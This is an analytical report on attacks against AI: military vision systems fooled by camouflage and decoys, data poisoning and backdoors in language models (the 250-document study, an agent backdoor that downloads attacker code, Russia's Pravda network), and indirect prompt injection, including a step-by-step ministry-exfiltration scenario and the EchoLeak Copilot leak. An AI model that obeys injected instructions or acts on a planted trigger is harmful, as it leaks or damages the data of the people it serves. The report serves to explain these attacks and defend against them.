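The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has worked on the problem since at least 2019, when it announced a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). DARPA (2019) explained that existing defences protected only against specific attacks that their designers had defined in advance. GARD was meant to produce defences against a broader range of attacks.

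The programme also produced ways to measure whether a defence works. DARPA (2021) described Armory, a testbed where researchers can test their defences against known attacks in different scenarios. Armory uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that began outside GARD but that the programme helped develop. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that a DARPA official said in March 2024 that the agency had handed GARD's defensive tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

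GARD did not settle how much these attacks matter in war. According to the web page for its successor, DARPA's *SABER*, researchers have not practically demonstrated the attacks "in operational settings", so the risks to AI on the battlefield remain largely unknown. A former leader of the CIA's digital transformation is more alarmed, writing in The Cipher Brief that adversarial attacks "are not theoretical". But the article's military example, a drone that mistakes specially marked vehicles for civilian infrastructure, is hypothetical. Both statements can be true if the first is about combat and the second about laboratories.

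SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) aims to get better evidence by building a red team to attack American military systems under realistic conditions. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a plan in which the team prepares for four months, spends nine months on exercises against unmanned ground vehicles, repeats them with drones, and writes up its methods. The ground vehicle carries colour cameras and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, and the drone carries colour and thermal cameras. The team must consider how its attacks affect several sensors, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). The team will also receive different amounts of information about the target, to show how much an attacker's access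 matters.

Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, told SIGNAL Media that earlier work had focused too much on the model. An enemy can also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors, the data links or the software that passes pictures to the model. For example, an army that jams a drone's video link may not need a patch designed to fool the model.

DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) gives a May 2025 deadline for proposals and a program length of 24 months, so SABER should run until at least mid-2027. DARPA does not appear to have published any results yet.

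### Tyres, stripes and decoys

The war in Ukraine offers the best public evidence. In 2023 satellite pictures showed car tyres on the wings and bodies of Tu-95 bombers at Engels, a Russian air base some 300 miles from Ukraine. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) favours the explanation that the tyres were meant to confuse cruise missiles Ukraine was receiving. In the last part of their flight, these missiles find their targets by comparing an infrared picture with stored ones, and a layer of tyres could spoil the match. The War Zone's *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires* adds that the tyres might break up the aircraft's heat pattern. Some observers thought the tyres were instead armour against small drones.

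At a public event in September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that if you put tyres on a plane's wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone took this as official confirmation of Russia's motive for putting tyres on its bombers. Moore's remarks are better evidence that tyres can confuse the models than that Russia used them for that purpose, and she didn't say in the quoted remarks that the tyres had saved any bombers. She called them a "classic unclassified example", which suggests that the American military knows of others.

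She argued mainly that American users need to be able to label new pictures and retrain a model themselves so they can respond quickly. If retraining takes six months, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day and make the model fail again.

A newer case more closely resembles the attacks that researchers study. In late May 2026, pictures appeared online of Russian military trucks painted with zebra stripes or swirling leaf-like shapes. A Russian blogger said the paint was meant to confuse the Hornet, an American-made drone that uses AI to help with targeting in the last phase of its flight, according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a repost of a France 24 article. The stripes probably rely on being unfamiliar to the model. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas explains in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine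 Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) that zebra-striped trucks are unlikely to appear in training data, so a model may fail to recognise one. Nothing suggests that anyone optimised the stripes against a particular model.

There are good reasons to doubt that the paint does much. A thermal camera can still see the engine's heat. Humphreys' laboratory points out that people still fly the battlefield drones remotely, and a striped truck stands out to a human. The War Zone's *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* notes that Ukraine could train drones to hunt for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Experts told Chapple, in *Zebra Trucks*, that any vivid pattern is useful only for a short time.

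In UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026), a Ukrainian drone commander promised that his unit would hit the trucks "whatever they paint themselves as", though he would probably say so in any case. The Russian blogger thought the stripes were unlikely to affect modern algorithms, and his judgement is somewhat more telling because he had less reason to be negative. But paint is cheap, so the Russians may consider it worth the trouble if it makes even a few drones miss a truck while searching.

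Khomenko reports in *Russian Military Hides Supply Trucks as Civilian Vehicles to Evade Ukrainian Drones* that Russian forces have also disguised military trucks as civilian ones. This disguise is more robust than the stripes because it can deceive the human operator as well as the software. It also makes driving more dangerous for civilians.

Decoys cause the opposite error, in which a model or a person finds a target that isn't there. Russia has painted outlines of bombers on the tarmac at Engels and the outline of a submarine, with a fake tower, at a naval base. The War Zone judged in 2024 that Ukraine had used physical decoys even more than Russia. A decoy can pay for itself if the enemy fires an expensive missile at it. Outsiders can't easily tell whether an algorithm, a pilot or an intelligence officer made the mistake.

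### Chinese and American plans

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) is preparing systematically to fool enemy recognition systems. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes training in "counter-AI warfare". Troops learn to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors so that an opponent's AI misidentifies them. They also learn to feed the AI junk or corrupted data and to overload its computers with noise. Commanders practise noticing when their own machines are wrong. The Defense One version opens with an exercise in the Gobi Desert in which one side appeared to have destroyed the other's artillery but had walked into a trap.

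This fits an older strand of Chinese military thought. In *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, Stokes (2024) explains that Chinese scholars see modern war as a confrontation between systems. American forces get much of their strength from their networks, and the PLA hopes to exploit that dependence. Under that doctrine, an AI system that classifies images for many units is an obvious target, because one error can mislead them all.

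Neither account shows that the PLA could fool a current American system. Armies train for many things they can't yet do well, and an exercise against a friendly opponent shows little about a foreign model whose design is secret. The training is better evidence of intent, which the threat frameworks lacked.

The United States pursues the same methods. In 2024 General David Allvin, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, said that an inflatable F-35 was no longer enough, because an adversary with advanced algorithms would discount it immediately. The Air Force was therefore studying how to imitate a real aircraft's signature and the routine activity around it. Through SABER, DARPA asks researchers for techniques that produce "novel AI attack effects". DARPA presents these as a way to test American systems, but much of what SABER's red team learns about fooling a drone's camera would presumably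 work on a foreign drone too. Some allied research has similar uses, such as *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation.

CSET accepts in its primer that the ability to attack enemy AI might discourage rivals from deploying worrying weapons. But it argues that the benefits often don't outweigh the drawbacks, because the United States could instead lead by showing restraint, and because attacks might alienate AI researchers and the public. This argument is stronger against corrupting a foreign model's data than against hiding one's own vehicles, since armies have always used camouflage and no government is likely to give it up just because the observer is now a computer.

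### What the defences can do

The most direct response to a new disguise is to retrain the model on pictures of it, but getting enough pictures is difficult. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) uses 15 classes of military vehicle and only 24 real training images per class. Its test pictures, taken from the web, show vehicles under foliage, netting and multi-spectral camouflage. In most of them the vehicle is plainly visible, but the camouflage covers the details that distinguish one turreted, tracked vehicle from another. As the title suggests, generative AI can edit existing pictures to supply some of the missing variety. That could shorten Moore's six months considerably, though someone must still predict or spot the enemy's new disguise. Branka Marijan, a Canadian researcher quoted in the France 24 article, warns that a model trained too heavily on one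 pattern may start flagging similar things, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle.

**Adversarial training** tries to prepare a model for attacks before they happen. The developers take a picture of a truck, use the gradient to alter it so that the model misidentifies it, and then train the model to label the altered picture a truck. They repeat this throughout training. An attack of ten small steps needs ten calculations before each normal adjustment of the weights, so training can take about eleven times as much computing. The model is then usually harder to fool with changes of the kind and size the developers used, but often somewhat less accurate on ordinary pictures. It may gain little protection against other kinds of change. For example, a model that can withstand faint noise across a whole picture may still fail to recognise a bomber covered in tyres.

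**Randomised smoothing** offers something stronger, a mathematical guarantee. The defender makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and accepts the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let pA be the probability of the winning label on a noisy copy and pB the probability of the runner-up. The winning label then cannot change as long as the attacker's alteration is smaller than the radius

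R = σ/2·(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, about 1.28 for p = 0.9 and −1.28 for p = 0.1. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. The guarantee works because a small alteration barely shifts the cloud of noisy copies, so most of the votes don't change. It holds even if the attacker knows everything about the model or uses a method that nobody has invented yet.

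But 0.64 is a very small distance. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every value in the picture. Changing all 150,528 values by 1/255, the invisible alteration described earlier, gives a distance of about 1.52, and turning a single pixel from black to white gives 1.73. Both are outside the guarantee, and a printed patch is far outside it. The model may still read such pictures correctly, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

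The defender can get a larger radius by adding more noise, but the noise may hide a vehicle that is only a few pixels wide. Estimating pA and pB also means running the model many times on each picture, which is a heavy load for a drone's computer and still leaves a small chance of error. Researchers have designed separate guarantees for patches, but these generally assume a limit on the patch's size. Smoothing guarantees only that the label is stable. If a model has learned from corrupted data, or mistakes a tyre-covered bomber for a building, smoothing can make the wrong label just as stable as the right one.

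Combining sensors makes the enemy's task harder. Stripes that confuse a colour camera may not affect a thermal one, especially at longer infrared wavelengths. But an enemy can try to fool both with tyres or multi-spectral netting, and researchers are already developing attacks on combined sensors. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) describes an attack on detectors that use visible and infrared images together.

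The defender must also decide what happens when the sensors disagree. If either sensor can raise the alarm alone, an enemy must fool both to hide a truck but only one to pass off a decoy as real. If both must agree, the enemy can hide the truck by fooling one sensor but must fool both with the decoy. A commander who worries mostly about missing launchers should choose the first rule, and one who is short of missiles or about to fire near civilians should prefer the second.

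CSET expects most of the robustness to come from such system-level measures, including human oversight. A person will often see through a trick that fools a model, for example by recognising a striped truck as a truck. But this helps only if someone looks at the picture, which is why there are random checks on Kestrel's discard pile. Human review also needs a working link between the weapon and its operator. Lauren Kahn, a CSET analyst quoted by France 24, says better jamming in Ukraine has pushed developers towards drones that can operate without such a link. Some units instead fly drones on fibre-optic cables, which enemies can't jam by radio and keep a human in control as far as the cable reaches.

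## Can a state corrupt a model through what it learns from?

A state that corrupts a model's training data can plant a fault that remains in the model wherever people use it. This lasts longer than painting trucks to fool a recognition model, where an army has to start again once the defender retrains. Researchers have shown that data poisoning works on small language models and that a few hundred documents can plant a simple fault, but nobody has publicly shown that a state has done this to a frontier model. Russia's Pravda network, the best-documented attempt, gets its claims into chatbots' answers, but probably more through live web search than through training.

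A state has three main ways to corrupt a model: it can publish text where developers will collect it, tamper with the datasets and software they download, or release a finished model with hidden behaviour.

### The 250-document study

Developers usually build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. In post-training, developers use a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples to train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

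Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a certain share of the pretraining data, such as 0.1%. In October 2025 a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute challenged this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then a run of random word fragments, to teach the models to write gibberish whenever they saw the trigger. One hundred documents were too few. With 250, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it, although the largest had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

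An attack that needs a fixed number of documents is much harder to defend against than one that needs a fixed share of the training data. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (words or parts of words), or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. If the attacker had needed 0.1%, he would have had to plant about 155,000 such documents, or about nine million for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens. Developers could then have relied on the size of their datasets for protection. If 250 documents are enough however large the dataset is, adding more data doesn't protect the model and gives the attacker more places to plant them.

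A likely explanation is that the trigger phrase almost never appears in the clean text, so the model learns what should follow it almost entirely from the poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution of the poisoned text.

The study's choice of behaviour limits what it shows. Producing gibberish on command is about the simplest thing a model can learn, and a victim would soon notice it. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it straight after pretraining, and they did not put the models through realistic post-training. In its account of the study, Anthropic acknowledges that more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code, has proved harder to plant. It also acknowledges that the pattern may not hold for larger models. In a side experiment, continued training on clean text slowly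 weakened a similar backdoor.

Souly and colleagues also planted a more harmful behavior at a later stage, fine-tuning. They poisoned some of the training examples so that the model obeyed harmful requests when the trigger was present. Success again depended more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. A foreign state cannot easily tamper with fine-tuning examples from outside, but it might place someone at a contractor that writes them.

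### What later experiments add

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a backdoor that an intelligence service might want. They built agents that run commands on a user's computer, poisoning only the pretraining data and then giving the models clean post-training. The trigger was a certain kind of folder name in a request. On 92.7% of the test requests, the largest model, with four billion weights, issued a command that would download and run a program from the attacker's server at least once in 32 attempts.

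That measure makes the attack look more reliable than it is. If the command appeared in only 8% of individual attempts, it would appear at least once in 32 attempts about 93% of the time. But an attacker may need only one success on a computer that somebody uses every day.

The experiment confirms that a harmful backdoor can survive clean post-training, but it took far more than 250 documents. The poison, roughly half a million documents, made up 0.1% of the training data. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents, ten times the 250 figure, with a different and weaker trigger, and the model issued the command on just 1.4% of requests. They ran that version only once, so the exact rate is uncertain.

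An attacker must also get documents past the developer's filters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often comments planted under web articles would get through. Comments appeared on 3.4% of the pages in a large public web archive. About 72% of planted comments would survive conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the remaining pages would pass the quality filters of one open training dataset. Together, these rates imply that about 0.13% of the archive's pages could carry a planted comment into the dataset (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055).

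At that rate, an attacker who tried pages at random would need about 190,000 of them to get 250 comments into the dataset. If he tried only pages with comments, he would need about 6,300, which automated posting could easily manage. A real attack would probably be harder, because Graf and colleagues only simulated the comments, and moderators might delete real ones. The comments also averaged under 40 words, while the poisoned documents in the 2025 study averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments might not have the same effect.

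Graf and colleagues then tested whether planted text could change a model's opinions, such as making it prefer Boeing to Airbus. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, poisoning 0.1% of the data raised the preference for the attacker's choice from 52.5% to 71.5%. Post-training on clean data removed most of this effect, leaving the preference at 54.0% with poison and 51.3% without it. Larger models lost more of the planted opinion than smaller ones.

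Hu and colleagues found the reverse for their backdoor, which was stronger in larger models. The difference may be that post-training includes many ordinary questions but not the secret trigger. If so, a state would find it easier to plant a hidden response to an obscure phrase than to change what a model says about a subject people write about constantly, such as the war in Ukraine.

### The Pravda network

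Russia appears to be attempting the harder task. "Pravda" is a Moscow-based network of websites that republish Russian propaganda. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, cited in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Writers describe the network as Kremlin-backed, Kremlin-linked or Russian-aligned, so it is probably state-backed, but there is less public evidence of this than there is for an operation run by Russian officers.

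NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, argued in March 2025 that the network's real target was AI. Researchers use the term "LLM grooming" for seeding the web with claims so that large language models will repeat them. NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on false claims the network had spread. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, the chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5% of answers, identified them as disinformation in 48.2% and gave no clear verdict in 18.2%.

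Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got much lower figures a month later. They put 13 questions to four chatbots several times, from Britain and Switzerland, and collected 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Pravda sites were cited in 34 answers (8%), and most of those included a warning about the claim or its source. Alyukov and colleagues blame "data voids", subjects on which reliable outlets have published little or nothing, so that a chatbot searching the web finds mainly propaganda.

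They also criticise NewsGuard, fairly, for not publishing all its questions and for choosing obscure ones designed to get past safety filters. They add that NewsGuard mixed answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it, but the breakdown in The Decoder counts the flagged claims separately.

Other researchers have since asked different questions. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) tested four chatbots in five languages on the war in Ukraine. Demos, a British think tank, tested five models on claims from one Russian outlet under EU sanctions, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), GDI deliberately chose subjects that mainstream media had not covered. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), from NATO's strategic communications centre in Riga, collected more than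 18,000 answers to questions about Latvia's parliamentary election.

| Test | Subject of the questions | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | Claims spread by Pravda | Repeating the claim | 33.5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Mostly narrow claims spread by Pravda | Supporting the claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas | The war in Ukraine | Citing any Russian state-attributed source | 18% |
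| Demos | Claims from one sanctioned outlet | Supporting or amplifying the claim | About 17% |
| GDI | Subjects without mainstream coverage | Repeating a contested or false claim | 70–71% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | Latvia's election | Citing a source that a hostile state owns or influences | 34.6% in Russian, 9.8% in English, 4.0% in Latvian |

Much of the variation comes from the choice of questions. Maristany de las Casas found Russian state-attributed sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to slanted ones and 24% of answers to questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. A tester could have reported any of those numbers as the result. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, all 34 citations of Pravda appeared in answers to the ten questions that closely matched its stories. None of the 96 answers to the three questions about widely debunked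 claims cited Pravda.

Prompts probably do not explain the whole gap. Alyukov and colleagues took five of their questions from NewsGuard and got 160 answers to them. Even if all 21 bad answers had come from those five questions, the rate would have been 13%, well below NewsGuard's 33.5%. The two teams also tested different sets of chatbots and used different rules to judge the answers. Google's Gemini gave about two-thirds of the bad answers that Alyukov and colleagues found, so the choice of chatbots could affect the rate considerably.

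The most recent work supports the lower estimates for ordinary use. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, argue that earlier researchers overstated the problem mainly because they asked too few questions. Using an automated system, they found that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less than those researchers suggested, and least often when asked general questions about Ukraine. When the chatbots present the Kremlin's view, they question it more than half the time.

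Ridl, a website that analyses Russian affairs, argues that the high and low figures are compatible because propaganda works best on obscure subjects. That seems right, and it makes the risk somewhat more serious than the low averages suggest. When people ask a chatbot whether a strange story they saw on social media is true, they are asking the kind of narrow question that chatbots answer worst.

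Gaps in reliable coverage and deliberate manipulation are not always separate problems. A propagandist can create a gap by inventing a story with names and places that no reliable outlet has mentioned. Lawfare describes how the Russian operation Storm-1516 spreads such stories across fringe sites until they turn up in searches. Alyukov and colleagues accept that people can create these gaps, known as data voids, artificially, but they see little evidence that Pravda's mass publication of articles has groomed the models.

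### Training or live search?

Most of these tests could not show whether a model had learned a claim in training or had just looked it up. Many chatbots search the web before answering, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. If a chatbot cites a Pravda article from last week, it must have found the article through search, because developers finished training the model earlier. To detect an effect on training, a tester would have to switch off search and compare the model with one trained on the same data without the Pravda articles.

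The evidence mostly suggests that state propaganda reaches AI assistants' answers through search. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found no increase in exposure before Latvia's election, and attribute the differences between languages mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources. An assistant that searches in Russian finds more Russian state media. The Demos researchers also warn about false material that propagandists place on respectable-looking websites for chatbots to find.

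The network's articles could still have some effect on training. Hershkovitz (2026) notes in *Data Poisoning Primer* that its material has entered some language editions of Wikipedia, which developers use heavily. As a rough estimate, if each of the 3.6 million articles contained 500 tokens and all of them reached a training set of two trillion tokens, they would make up 0.09% of it. In Graf and colleagues' study, a similar share moved the largest model's preferences by less than three percentage points, measured after post-training. Frontier developers train on more data and remove many duplicates, so Pravda's real share is probably much smaller. The articles might have more influence on obscure claims that nobody else writes about, but these studies did not measure that.

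A company can block a website within a day to stop its chatbot from citing it. But if the model learned a false claim during training, the company must retrain it or add a correction, which may not work. Alyukov and colleagues also warn against exaggerating Pravda's success, since the people who run Kremlin campaigns exaggerate it themselves to justify their budgets.

### Tampered datasets and software packages

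A state can also tamper with the data that developers download. Some public datasets contain only a list of web addresses, and each developer fetches the pages or pictures separately. If the owner of an address lets it lapse, an attacker can buy it and change what later downloads contain. Wikipedia is also vulnerable because dataset builders often use periodic snapshots of it. An attacker who edits an article just before a snapshot can get text into the copy even if volunteers remove it an hour later. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that attackers could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of one widely used training dataset.

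Attackers can take a more direct route through software. Programmers usually install packages of ready-made code, which install further packages in turn. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, describe an attack in late 2022 on users of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building AI models. The test version of PyTorch relied on a package called torchtriton. Attackers uploaded a malicious package with the same name to the main public index of Python software, and the standard installation program gave that index priority. The fake package collected user names, system details and private files from victims' computers.

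The model files that developers share can also carry malicious code. Files in a common format, pickle, can run commands when someone opens them. Smith and Ingram report that in early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, and that such files were still appearing a year later. They do not attribute these cases to any state.

Smith and Ingram, who work at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, argue that an attacker with access to a victim's computers will often find conventional hacking easier than mathematical attacks on the model. An intruder on a developer's machine can steal passwords or change the training data and weights directly. One advantage for the defender is that an engineer who finds malicious code in a package can delete it.

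### Models that arrive with hidden behaviour

Whoever trains a model can deliberately build faults into it. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) distinguish a model that performs worse than it should from one that serves somebody else's interests. The second kind might favour one government's views or misbehave only when triggered. In the extreme case, it would pursue a foreign government's interests on its own initiative, though Banerjee and Aarne think current models cannot yet do this. They consider political bias the least worrying of these because ordinary testing can reveal it.

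A backdoor is easier to picture in an image-recognition model. Smith and Ingram reproduce an experiment in which a model read a stop sign correctly, but read it as a speed limit sign after someone stuck a yellow square on it. In Kestrel, the fictional satellite system, a dishonest contractor could teach the image model to discard any picture that shows a certain mark on a vehicle's roof. The mark would work far more reliably than a camouflage pattern designed by an outsider, because the model would have learned to respond to it.

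Allied governments and companies have a practical reason to worry about this because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Users can run these models without sending data to China, but they still depend on how the Chinese developer trained them.

CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, evaluated several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025. It found that a common method of bypassing safety rules worked far more often on them than on American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek models were also more likely to obey hostile instructions in material they read, and the models more often repeated misleading Chinese government narratives. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI abroad, but outsiders can check much of the evaluation because DeepSeek's model weights are public.

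In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 model wrote insecure code more often when the request mentioned a subject that Beijing considers sensitive, such as Tibet, even though the subject was irrelevant to the code. This looks like a backdoor, in which a trigger phrase produces a harmful result. CrowdStrike suggested that the behavior might be a side effect of political training, and did not claim that anyone had planted it.

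That explanation is plausible. Chinese rules require public AI services to follow the Communist Party's line, so developers have a publicly known reason to train their models to refuse or evade when certain words appear. A model trained this way on "Tibet" may also do worse work when the word appears. Alternatively, any unusual detail might distract the model. A saboteur would have little reason to choose a trigger that foreign testers were likely to try.

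Weak resistance to harmful requests is similarly ambiguous, because a company may spend less on safety training just to save money, and the result looks the same as deliberate neglect. Testers can narrow the possibilities by comparing how the model responds to prompts with sensitive words and to prompts with equally unusual harmless ones. They can also examine the flaws in its code. The same exploitable flaw every time would suggest design, while a scattering of different mistakes would suggest carelessness. Even then, testers would be inferring the developer's intentions from the model's behaviour. A ministry can refuse to let such a model write its software without settling the question, because insecure code is dangerous whatever the cause.

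American and European models may not be free of foreign influence either. In Maristany de las Casas's tests, ChatGPT cited more Russian state-attributed sources than DeepSeek did. Outsiders can also tamper with a Chinese model's training. Banerjee and Aarne report that an independent researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that later let users bypass DeepSeek R1's safety rules. If one person can do that, a backdoor in a Chinese model is weak evidence of who put it there.

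### Keeping poison out and finding what gets in

In May 2025 the NSA's AI Security Center, CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance on AI data security. It covers the data supply chain, maliciously altered data, and "drift", the gradual change that makes training data out of date. The agencies advise organisations to choose reliable sources, record where data came from, restrict who can change it, and use cryptographic hashes and digital signatures to detect tampering.

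A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one letter of the file will almost certainly change the code. If a dataset's builder records a hash for every picture, later users can detect when someone has bought a lapsed web address and replaced the pictures there. Signatures would similarly help developers recognise fake software packages. But hashes and signatures show only that a file has not changed and who vouched for it. A Pravda article with a complete record of its origin is still propaganda, and an open-weight model with a valid signature may still contain something harmful that its developer put there.

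**Filtering** removes some material that was bad from the start. When Tilde, a Latvian company, built a model for 34 European languages, it blocked web domains that European authorities had restricted for propaganda. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026), in *TildeOpen LLM*, report that the Russian text still contained anti-Ukrainian and anti-Western material. They sorted the Russian text into 200 topics and removed those related to geopolitics, history, war and LGBT subjects, about 5% of the Russian documents. This is a crude but effective way to remove propaganda. It must also have removed honest Russian writing on the same subjects, which leaves a data void in the model's Russian training data.

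Filters are less effective against a small, deliberate attack. If an attacker plants 2,500 documents and a filter catches 90%, 250 remain. Hu and colleagues found that poison written as ordinary technical prose worked better than poison that imitated a chatbot's conversations. Such prose is also harder for a filter to detect. Some developers use a model to rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues tested this and found that it removed gibberish and other unnatural strings but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims. They suggest treating readers' comments separately from the article above them, and giving less weight to sites where anyone can post without logging in.

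**Backdoor detection** means looking for the fault in the finished model. Ordinary tests are nearly useless for this. The poisoned models that Hu and colleagues built scored as well as clean ones on general benchmarks, and never issued the malicious command when given a standard set of harmless requests. Guessing the trigger is also impractical if the attacker chose it well. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word sequences, and a tester who tried a million a day would need about 2,700 years to try them all.

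A defender who has the model's weights can do better by choosing a harmful output and using the gradient, as in an evasion attack, to search for inputs that produce it. But he has to guess the right output, and the search may find such inputs even in a clean model, since every model has some. Smith and Ingram also warn about compression, which users often apply so that a model will run on cheaper hardware. Researchers have built models whose hidden behaviour appears only after compression, so testing the full model doesn't show that the compressed version soldiers carry is safe.

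Safety training does not reliably remove backdoors. Hu and colleagues cite 2024 work in which deliberately planted backdoors survived it. Hershkovitz, writing for an Israeli security institute, judges that methods for repairing a poisoned model are still immature and costly, and advises governments to assume that some poisoning will succeed.

It therefore makes sense to limit what a poisoned model can do. Software outside the model can block a backdoored agent from running any command that is not on an approved list. Hu and colleagues consider this more practical than guaranteeing clean data. Such a list doesn't protect against an agent that writes subtly insecure code, because the agent is allowed to write code. People or other software would have to check the code before anyone used it.

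Chatbots that search the web need a different safeguard. GDI proposes that companies exclude sites controlled by hostile states from answers, using a regularly updated list. This would block many direct citations, but propagandists can move their articles to other sites. Maristany de las Casas found ChatGPT citing an article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, that a little-known Azerbaijani site had republished. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search companies warn users when reliable sources are scarce and work with news organisations to fill the gaps. Filling the gaps would take longer than blocking a domain, but it would leave fewer subjects that only propagandists cover.

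## Can hostile text take over an AI agent?

If a chatbot's live search finds a web page that contains instructions, and the model can send mail or run code, the model may carry them out. Researchers have used this kind of prompt injection to get confidential data out of Microsoft's office assistant, and contestants in a public competition hijacked agents built on all 13 of the frontier models they attacked. The best models of 2026 resist prompt injection far better than those of 2024. No one appears to have publicly attributed the hijacking of a government or company agent to a state.

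### Orders and reading matter in one stream

A language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. Software joins the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and any documents the task requires into one long text, and the model predicts what should come next, one token at a time. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, an account of US government tests, explains that current agents generally need to combine instructions and data in this way.

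During post-training, developers teach the model to follow instructions, which it learns to recognise partly by their wording and position. It usually treats a letter as something to read, but an outsider can sometimes get it to obey a sentence in the letter by wording that sentence like an instruction.

David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. A candidate with no access to the recruiter's system hides a sentence in his CV telling the model to approve him, and the model does. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

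Suppose a foreign officer wants to steal a negotiating position from a trade ministry's archive. The ministry uses an AI assistant for its mail, so he writes to it posing as a conference organiser and includes a passage meant for the assistant.

| Stage | What happens | What could stop the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | The email reaches a clerk's inbox | A filter that recognises text aimed at an AI model |
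| Reading | The clerk asks for help with the day's mail, and the software adds the email to the model's input | Software that removes hidden text and marks the rest as an outsider's words |
| Obeying | The model takes a passage in the email as an order | Training that teaches the model to rank the clerk's request above anything in the mail |
| Searching | The assistant finds the negotiating position in the archive | A rule that closes the archive while the assistant handles outside mail |
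| Drafting | The assistant copies the document into a reply | A program that blocks archive material in messages to outsiders |
| Sending | The reply leaves the ministry | A clerk who must approve every outgoing message |
| Afterwards | The officer reads the document | Nothing, though a log could help the ministry find the leak and prevent another |

The filter, the marking and the training only make the model less likely to obey a hostile email. The closed archive, the check on drafts and the clerk's approval still work after the model has obeyed, so they are more useful against an officer who can keep rewriting his email. The clerk's approval is probably the least reliable of these three. The ministry bought the assistant to save the clerk from reading everything, and he may approve the fortieth reply of the day without opening the attachment.

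### EchoLeak

In January 2025 the security company Aim Security found that a single email containing hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak internal data. Copilot is an assistant built into Microsoft's office programs, and it can read the mail and files its user can read. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that the victim didn't have to click on anything. When he later asked Copilot a question about his work, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents, follow the instructions and send confidential information to the attacker in a web request.

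Aim Security got past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions, its filter for outgoing links and its list of approved web addresses. Copilot lacked a barrier, like the closed archive in the ministry example, between outsiders' mail and internal files.

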